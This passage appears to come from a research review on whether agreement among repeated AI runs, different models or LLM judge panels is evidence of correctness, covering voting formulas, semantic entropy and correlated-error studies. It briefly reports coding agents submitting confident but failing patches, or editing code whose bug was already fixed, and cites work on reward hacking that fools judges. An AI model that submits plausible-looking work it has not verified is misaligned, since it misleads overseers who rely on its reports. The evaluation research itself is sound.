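With more than two possible answers, two runs can both be wrong and still disagree. Ten runs that each make a different mistake don't mislead anyone, because no two of them agree. The right answer can also win a vote with well under half the runs if the wrong runs are split among many answers. How much agreement is worth therefore depends on how often wrong runs give the same wrong answer.

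*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) gives a formula that includes this. Its inputs are the average accuracy a, the error correlation ρ, and the probability s that a wrong run gives the common wrong answer. Liu developed the formula for panels of different models, and it matched their accuracy on seven benchmarks to within about three percentage points on average. The mathematics applies equally to repeated runs of one agent, using that agent's own a, ρ and s.

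Liu assumes that each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its average is a, and its spread produces the correlation ρ. Each run is then right with that probability. A wrong run gives the common wrong answer with probability s and otherwise gives an answer that no other run gives. Writing k = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that all n runs are right is the product of

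(ak + j)/(k + j) for j = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

The probability that all n are wrong is the same product with 1 − a in place of a. Multiplying that by sⁿ gives the probability that they all reach the same wrong answer. Liu calls this the shared-error floor because no method based only on agreement can detect these errors.

Take five runs with a = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, so that k = 1. They are all right with probability

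0.6/1 × 1.6/2 × 2.6/3 × 3.6/4 × 4.6/5 ≈ 0.344,

and all wrong with probability

0.4/1 × 1.4/2 × 2.4/3 × 3.4/4 × 4.4/5 ≈ 0.168.

If s = 1, as on a yes-or-no question, five wrong runs always agree, so a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.344/(0.344 + 0.168), or about 0.67. If s = 0.8, five wrong runs agree with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, and a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.86. If s = 0.2, five wrong runs almost never agree, and a unanimous answer is right with probability above 0.999.

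Five matching answers from equally accurate and equally correlated runs can be weak or very strong evidence, depending on s. When s = 1, adding runs helps little, since ten unanimous runs would raise the probability only from 0.67 to 0.70. The dependence on s is a good reason to compare totals to the cent rather than passes and failures, provided that wrong runs tend to produce different totals.

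Tasks often have several tempting mistakes. For those tasks, Liu replaces sⁿ with s₁ⁿ + s₂ⁿ + …, with one term for each wrong answer. This matters most for multiple-choice questions, where there are few wrong answers that runs can give.

The formula treats s as the same for every task, which is a weakness. Suppose s averages 0.2 because one task in five contains a trap that leads every wrong run to the same mistake, while on the other tasks no two wrong runs make the same mistake. Five runs are then unanimously wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.168 rather than 0.2⁵ × 0.168, and a unanimous result is right with probability 0.91 rather than above 0.999. The invoice case could easily be like this, because a customer's mistaken instruction to round only at the end would lead nearly every wrong run to the same patch.

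### How unanimity can lower confidence

An additional run that agrees can also lower confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a Roman-era clay pot found in Britain and equally likely to have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element the test detects, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British rises until the fifth positive result, then falls back toward 50%, because a test that is wrong so often would rarely give a long series of positives unless the pot was contaminated.

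Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups, with error rates taken from experiments on witnesses. If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty, then no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. They also mention a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to condemn him. With plausible error rates, their model supports the rule.

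A similar calculation works for agent runs. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and runs are normally independent and 80% accurate. There is also a 5% chance that a hidden common cause, such as a misleading file, makes every run give the same answer, which is right half the time.

Suppose all ten runs give answer A. If A is right, the probability of this result is 0.95 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.127. If A is wrong, the probability is 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025. The probability that A is right is therefore 0.127/(0.127 + 0.025), or about 84%. The probability of the common cause rises from 5% to 33%.

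If only eight of the ten runs give A, that rules out the common cause, which would have made all ten agree. The eight supporting runs multiply the odds by 4⁸ and the two dissenting runs divide them by 4², which leaves odds of 4,096 to 1. That is a probability of over 99.9%, compared with 84% when all ten runs agree. The probability also falls as unanimous groups get larger, from 94% with three runs to 59% with twenty.

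How far this applies to real runs depends on the assumptions. If the common cause makes each run give the favored answer 95% of the time instead of always, the agreed answer has a 99.3% chance of being right when eight of ten runs agree and an 89% chance when all ten do. If the common cause leads to the right answer nine times in ten, as a memory of a public fix might, the chance when all ten agree is 97%.

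The assumption that every task is equally hard matters even more. Suppose the 80% is an average over two equally common kinds of task, one that runs always get right and one that they get right 60% of the time. Unanimity is then mostly a sign of an easy task. The paradox disappears, because ten out of ten gives 95% and eight out of ten gives only 92%. An evaluator should therefore not prefer agents that disagree with themselves. Unanimity is suspicious when runs agree more often than expected for a task of that difficulty, and judging this requires separate evidence about how hard the task is.

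### What the formulas leave out

An average ρ can describe a pool of tasks well and still be useless for any one of them. In the pool where runs are right 90% of the time on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, suppose each task has two possible answers. When five runs agree, they are right 78% of the time over the whole pool. But they are almost always right on easy tasks and right only 1.4% of the time on hard ones, so the 78% figure is far off for every task. An evaluator who can tell the two kinds of task apart, even roughly, should do a separate calculation for each.

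An average over pairs of runs can also hide how larger groups behave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often three models all fail together. For example, if three runs are each wrong on 20% of tasks, with no correlation between any two of them, all three could be wrong together on 4% of tasks, or never. The majority would be wrong on 4% of tasks in the first case and 12% in the second, because exactly two runs would then fail on 12% of tasks.

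Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that average correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse. This can happen when errors are concentrated in a subgroup. Suppose five judges each err 20% of the time with ρ = 0.5. An evaluator then adds new items, making up a fifth of the total, on which the same three judges always err and the other two are always right. The majority is wrong on every new item. But six of the ten pairs of judges include one who errs on the new items and one who does not, and the correlation within these pairs drops enough to lower the average from 0.5 to 0.4. By the formula, the effective number of judges rises from 1.7 to 1.9.

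The inputs are also hard to obtain, because estimating a and ρ normally requires tasks with known answers. To calculate ρ, Yu and colleagues take the share of tasks on which two runs are both right, subtract a², and divide by a(1 − a). If each run is right on 60% of tasks and both are right on 48%, ρ is (0.48 − 0.36)/0.24, or 0.5. Liu estimates that a few hundred tasks with known answers are enough to predict the accuracy of a vote fairly precisely. But agent tasks can take hours to run, and evaluators often want to know about tasks for which nobody has checked answers.

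*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores, however closely they agree, cannot reveal an error that all the judges share unless there is some outside check or further assumption. If every judge scores a patch two points too high, the scores are exactly what accurate judges would give a patch that was two points better. If the outside check is a single stronger judge, random errors in its scores look just like errors shared by all the other judges. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two checks that err independently, ideally of different kinds, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

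Logic can sometimes provide a partial check for shared errors without known answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In their example, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check detects those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, where both models reject the true claim, because their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth. The check therefore gives a minimum rate of shared error, and a minimum of zero is not evidence that the models err independently.

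## Repeating one agent: does agreement with itself predict correctness?

To measure whether agreement predicts correctness, researchers can run one model or agent many times on tasks with known answers, then compare its accuracy on tasks where the runs agree with its accuracy on tasks where they don't. In these tests, agreement is a useful sign of a right answer for some models but almost uninformative for others.

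### Voting and semantic entropy

Interest in the question began with a method for improving answers. In 2022 a common way to get language models to solve arithmetic problems was chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model usually wrote a single solution, taking the most probable next word at each step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced this with self-consistency decoding, which has three steps:

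1. Give the model a few worked examples and the question.
2. Sample many solutions (40 in the main experiments), with some randomness in the choice of words.
3. Ignore the reasoning and take the most common final answer.

One problem used by Wang and colleagues asks for the distance between two stops on Henry's 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Google's PaLM-540B, writing a single solution, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of its sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers.

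On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of solutions that agreed with the winning answer was also highly correlated with accuracy, so Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model's answer is unreliable. Agreement provided information that the probability of a single solution did not, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Weighting each vote by that probability, adjusted for length, therefore made almost no difference. Voting couldn't help where right answers were too rare to win. When LaMDA, an older Google model, had to join the last letters of four words, its accuracy was 8.2% with or without voting.

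Voting needs answers that are easy to match, such as numbers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, extended the idea to answers written as sentences. Their measure, semantic entropy, also takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Use a smaller language model to judge whether each answer implies the other, given the question, and group answers that imply each other.
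3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get pᵢ, and calculate −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The result is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, lowers it to 0.33.

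*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version of semantic entropy that uses the share of samples in each group instead of the model's probabilities. This version also works for agent runs, where an evaluator may see only the results. It can distinguish cases that have the same agreement rate. When six of ten runs agree, the entropy is 0.67 if the other four share one answer and 1.23 if they all give different answers.

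They scored the method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Farquhar and colleagues warned that the method is not suited to mistakes that a model makes consistently because it learned them in training. The value of agreement therefore depends on how many of a model's mistakes are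 of that kind.

### From sampled answers to agent runs

An agent's early choices affect everything that follows. If its first search finds the wrong document, later steps may build on it without any further mistake in reasoning. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested whether agreement between runs still predicts correctness in this setting. Mehta ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document, for a total of 8,000 runs. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer.

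Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions the ten runs contained. The four models were right 82–87% of the time on questions with at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time on questions with four or more. The gap was largest for Gemini (86.5% against 41.2%) and smallest for Llama (82.3% against 64.7%).

Voting helped these agents much less than it had helped PaLM. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 2 points for Llama and by less than 1 point for the others. Mehta's explanation is that agents' errors are often systematic, so more runs tend to repeat an error instead of outvoting it. Answering only when all three runs agreed was more useful. For three of the models, this raised accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88%, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered.

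Gemini was the exception. Its accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4% when three answers matched, even though the similarity of its routes predicted correctness better than it did for any other model. An evaluator who compared only Gemini's answers would have missed most of the available evidence about whether they were correct.

Agreement was also better than the models' stated confidence at detecting wrong answers. On the same 100 questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65–0.74 across the three models compared, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48–0.55.

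Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a similar gap for agents that do office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, did 19 tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. When a model's runs called nearly the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of at least 0.9), 90.2% of them succeeded, compared with 61.2% when the sequences were less alike. Similarity in the details given to the tools, such as search terms and message texts, did not significantly predict success.

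Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a run as correct only if it called every tool on a required list. If half the runs skip a required contact lookup, those runs fail and the tool sequences become less alike. This makes the difference between 90.2% and 61.2% weaker evidence than it first appears. The scoring doesn't guarantee a link between similarity and correctness, though, since ten runs that all skip the lookup would be perfectly similar and all wrong.

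### How much of the gap is task difficulty?

As the calculations above showed, agreement may be mostly a sign that a task is easy. Yagubyan reports no control for difficulty, but Mehta controls for it by rating each HotpotQA question by the average accuracy of all four models, which gave 132 easy, 32 medium and 36 hard questions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate each model was on questions with at most two action sequences than on questions with four or more.

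| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 |

Most of the gap disappears among questions of similar difficulty. When Mehta controlled for difficulty as a continuous variable, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was still −0.49 for Gemini, but only −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in accuracy that difficulty leaves unexplained.

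The negative figures for hard questions come partly from the scoring, which rejected answers such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". Under a more lenient rule, all four models were 9 to 16 points more accurate on hard questions when their routes were consistent. Controlling for difficulty may also remove too much, because the difficulty rating is partly based on each model's own accuracy.

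Whether the confounding matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If tasks vary in difficulty and the evaluator doesn't know which are hard, agreement is useful because it helps identify the easy ones. But capability evaluations often focus on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability, where agreement is much less reassuring. On Mehta's hard questions, a model's runs followed at most two routes in 61 cases, and the scoring marked the majority answer wrong in 52 of them. He estimates that about 30% of those 52 answers were right but worded differently, which would still leave about 36 of the 61 wrong.

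### Models that repeat their mistakes

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) audited agreement as a measure of confidence. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

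Agreement was positively related to correctness in every comparison, but never strongly. The rank correlations between the share of samples that agreed and whether the majority was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Each model's correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA. This fits the earlier point that wrong runs match less often when there are many possible answers, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

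The full-size GPT-4.1 had the weakest correlation on GPQA, even though its samples agreed the most. At least 80% of its samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini reached the same level of agreement in 62% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model was slightly less accurate overall, so its extra agreement did not reflect extra knowledge.

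The 48% figure may be too high. These accuracies are low for GPT-4.1 on this benchmark, and the students wrote their own prompts. Ding also notes that a few questions may have a wrong answer key. A wrong key distorts the results most where agreement is high, because it marks a correct answer that the runs agree on as an error. Wrong keys are less likely to explain the difference between the two models, since both answered the same questions. Ding repeated the comparison in May 2026 with fixed model versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did, at identical accuracy, but the repeat was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement was a weaker predictor.

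Some of the agreement was unrelated to the science. Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 questions and asked them again. A model that chose an answer for its content should have chosen the same content under its new letter. GPT-4.1's majority choice had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and the mini model's for 35%. Both models also chose option D less often than chance, whatever it contained. Fifty samples taken with the options in one order can therefore agree partly because of that order.

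In a small check on newer models, Ding drew ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions from three Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. This resembles the GPT-4.1 result, but the overall accuracy of these two Claude models differs by only about two of the 48 questions.

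Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of mistake in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if a model's most probable answer and 15 randomly sampled answers all meant the same thing and were wrong. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve in this way, repetition can reveal a smaller share of their remaining mistakes.

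Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for inconsistent errors and only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones. This follows partly from its definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy near zero whether or not they are right. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers to predict errors from a model's internal activity, and these scored 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent errors when trained on the same kind of question. The models' internal states therefore differed somewhat between repeated right answers and repeated wrong ones, even though the answers were consistent in both cases.

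### Coding agents that always submit

A coding agent can fail repeatedly on the same bug. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta ran four models five times each on 50 of the Python bugs in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but only 44% of its patches passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its patches failed.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five submissions and no passes |
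|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

For most tasks, either all five runs of a model passed or none did. Someone who saw only that every run had finished with a plausible patch could not have told these cases apart.

On GPT-5's 19 tasks, Mehta reports an average text similarity of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, between failed patches for the same task. This doesn't support his description of them as nearly identical. The failed patches were also no more alike than usual, since GPT-5's repeated patches scored 0.29 across all tasks. Patches for unrelated tasks scored 0.01, but that is a weak comparison because they usually change different files.

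Patches can share a mistaken idea without sharing much text. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy silently converted a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table, and the right fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead took the task to be keeping the conversion and adding a warning about a future change, and none passed. GPT-5 misread the task the same way and also failed five times.

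Simple instructions did little to prevent such misreadings. When Mehta told the agents to state their understanding of the bug before editing, GPT-5's pass rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. Telling GPT-5 to write a failing test first barely changed its pass rate, though it reduced the number of tasks with five failed submissions from 19 to 16.

Mehta also tested the agents on bugs that no longer existed. For ten of the tasks, he applied the developers' correct patch before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. The right response was to find that the bug was gone and submit an empty patch. With five runs per task, each model submitted a non-empty patch in 60–90% of its runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting an empty patch 40% of the time.

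This experiment is close to the test of understanding proposed at the start, because the bug report stays the same while the right answer changes. An agent that edits the code either way is responding to the report more than to the state of the program. The scoring is a little harsh, since it counted any non-empty patch as a failure, even one that only added a harmless test. Some agents may also have failed because they trusted the false bug report, not because they couldn't see that the code worked.

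### Ten ratings with the information of one or two

Evaluators who use language models to grade work often combine several ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested how much this helps. Seven open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters judged whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. Each model rated each item ten times, under three prompts, and the researchers had human labels for comparison.

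In the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ratings of the same item had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of runs. Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlations separately for right and wrong answers, so the difference between the two groups doesn't explain them. Each rating is a single judgment, so the figures don't transfer directly to agents that take many steps.

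They then gave the ratings, without the human labels, to a standard statistical model that infers error rates from the pattern of agreement and assumes that ratings of the same item are independent. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and data, the statistical model underestimated the total error rate (the rate of wrongly accepted answers plus the rate of wrongly rejected ones) every time, by a median of 31 percentage points. If the ratings were independent, a grader that gave ten yeses to some items and ten noes to the rest would almost never be wrong, but a grader that repeats its first impression produces the same pattern whether or not that impression is correct.

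More ratings did not fix this. In a simulation with a true total error rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.9, the statistical model estimated about 3% whether it had three ratings per item or twenty. Zhang and Martinez propose a model that also estimates the correlation. It works well when the correlation is moderate, but at 0.9 it still underestimated the error rate by about 19 points.

### Why agreement works for some models and not others

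These results fit together if a model makes two kinds of mistakes, ones that vary between runs and ones that repeat. Comparing runs can reveal only the first kind. Suppose two agents each get 70 of 100 tasks right by majority vote. The first is unanimous on 60 of its 70 right answers and 6 of its 30 wrong ones, so 9% of its unanimous answers are wrong. The second is unanimous on all 70 right answers and 27 of the 30 wrong ones, so 28% of its unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 30% of all its answers. The second agent looks more dependable because its runs agree more often, but their agreement is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

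The most direct measure of whether agreement predicts correctness is the rise in accuracy from keeping only high-agreement answers. The table reports this rise for Mehta's HotpotQA agents, keeping answers on which all three runs agreed, and for Ding's GPQA samples, keeping answers with at least 80% agreement.

| Model and benchmark | Share of cases kept | Accuracy on those | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
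| Llama 3.1 70B, HotpotQA | 54% | 87% | 74% |
| GPT-5, HotpotQA | 55% | 88% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HotpotQA | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, HotpotQA | 65% | 73% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought, GPQA | 59% | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA | 62% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA | 88% | 64% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 77% | 52% | 48% |

On each benchmark, agreement helped most for models that often disagreed with themselves. The rows cover different tasks and rules, so comparisons are mainly useful within one benchmark.

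It is less clear why some models repeat their mistakes so often. Experiments support two causes, the sampling settings and the order of the options. Mehta varied the temperature on 20 of the HotpotQA questions. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the same route in all five runs of every question, and at 0.7 it averaged 1.7 routes. Its accuracy was 85% at both settings. Gemini 3 Pro at first repeated the same actions in over 99% of runs even at 0.7, but this came from a configuration problem. The service that ran the model did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second setting. The evidence for option order comes from Ding's shuffling experiment, which used only 48 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

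The most widely discussed cause, still a conjecture, is post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on preferred answers. Ding suggests that this can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, and points out that OpenAI described a related loss of calibration in GPT-4 in 2023. This would explain why GPT-4.1 repeats itself so much, but Ding did not test it. Comparing GPT-4.1 with its mini version can't confirm or rule it out, because the two models may differ in much more than post-training. A better experiment would sample answers to the same questions from one model before and after post-training. If the conjecture is right, agreement should rise more than accuracy, and unanimous errors should become more common.

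Tan and colleagues suggest two other possible causes, widespread misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training, but they don't test these either. For agents, Mehta suggests that an early wrong action commits the run to a wrong answer, which is plausible but also unproven. Researchers could test this by replacing the first action with a better one and restarting the run from there.

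Evaluators should also be careful about preferring a model because it is more consistent. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured a different kind of consistency, namely whether a model that produces an example of a concept later accepts it as valid. Across ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the more consistent ones were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had identified, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept, and ten models are too few to show that consistency itself caused the difference between models.

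None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and applying one model's results to another is risky, since results differed between GPT-4.1 and its mini version and between Gemini and GPT-5. An evaluator can instead build the last table for the agent in question, using the same sampling settings and a set of tasks with checked answers that are similar in difficulty and format to the ones at issue. This takes a fair number of tasks, because even with 182 GPQA questions, Ding's estimate that 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong had a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 56%.

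## Comparing different models: how independent are their errors?

Comparing runs of one model can't reveal the mistakes it makes every time, so evaluators often add a second model, preferably from another company. If Claude and Gemini both write the same invoice patch, that seems better evidence than two matching patches from Claude. How much better depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Almost all the evidence on this comes from single answers to short questions rather than long agent runs.

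### Why only diversity of errors helps

A basic finding of research on ensembles, which combine several predictors into one, is that a group can outperform its members if the group is diverse. Models can differ in company, size, training data or writing style, but a difference helps only if it makes them fail on different tasks. Suppose three models each get eight of ten yes-or-no tasks right. If all three fail on tasks 1 and 2, a majority vote also gets eight right, even if the models explain their answers very differently. If instead the first fails on tasks 1 and 2, the second on 3 and 4, and the third on 5 and 6, the majority vote gets all ten right.

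Combining models that make different errors doesn't guarantee an improvement. If the first model fails on tasks 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 2 and 3, at least one model succeeds on every task. But the majority is wrong on three tasks, while each model is wrong on only two. A model can also differ from the others because it is worse. Evaluators therefore need to know how often two models fail the same task, and how often they give the same wrong answer when they do.

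### How often models share wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Helm, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions they both missed. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

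Random picking is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Some of the excess agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. Shared wrong answers still mislead an evaluator who relies on agreement, whatever their cause.

On Helm, agreement between two models depended more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. The regression fitted by Kim and colleagues predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 62% if they come from the same company. For two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts 74%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, company and base architecture mattered more than accuracy. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to agreement and sharing a base architecture about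 8, while a one standard deviation increase in both models' accuracy added 5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with capability using a different measure. An older measure, error consistency, asks how often two models are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, compares the options themselves, and also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. It equals

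(c − e)/(1 − e),

where c is the probability that answers drawn from the two models match, averaged over the questions. The chance level e is the match rate of two independent models that are right equally often and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 70% of the time on four-option questions, e is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3, or 0.52. If their answers match 76% of the time, CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5.

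Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, the more accurate groups had clearly higher CAPA. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Wrong answer keys may explain part of it. They cause shared right answers to be recorded as shared errors, and they account for a growing share of recorded errors as models improve.

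Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions on Colombian law, with four options each. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A few of the hardest questions were unfair because they depended on a document that the models never received.

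Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The strongest models clustered together regardless of which company made them, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence about errors, because accurate models agree mostly by choosing the correct answer. CAPA was designed to correct for agreement of this kind.

### Nine judges, or thirty-two

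Evaluators often use several models as judges and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the majority label of 100 human annotators.

On 1,000 pairs from one dataset, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Methods that weight the judges by their estimated reliability recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

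All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one pair. The nine were unanimous on 319 pairs, so on 29 they all gave the same wrong label. A unanimous verdict was therefore right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for nine independent judges of this quality.

Difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much the annotators disagreed, accounted for only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to which sentences are hard for models. The reference answers are also partly a matter of opinion, so when people are split over a sentence, the models' shared "error" may be a defensible reading that most annotators did not choose.

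More judges did not help much. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on the same three kinds of task, and the panel was worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. When the goal was to reproduce the full spread of human opinion rather than just the majority label, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen human annotators.

### What a second model family buys

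Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. They read the models' verdicts from their answers and with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect truth from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

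Joint error changed so little because one part of it depends only on the two models' error rates, and pairing models from different families doesn't reduce that part. In a fairer comparison, limited to the three families with more than one model, the part due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the other part stayed at about 5%. Joint error rates for individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so an evaluator would learn much more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the two models.

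Measuring how independent two models' errors are normally requires known answers. The check with contradictory claims, described earlier, doesn't need them, but it misses what Gorbett and colleagues call shared flips, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. If two models misread the tax rule in the invoice case in the same way, their answers will be consistent and the check won't detect the error.

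The check caught 71–98% of the shared errors in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset, but partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. With that tendency removed, it caught 30–78%. For the probes it caught as little as 5%, because they had been trained on both claims of each pair and rarely gave contradictory answers. The check therefore catches the smallest proportion of shared errors in models that answer consistently, which evaluators are most likely to trust.

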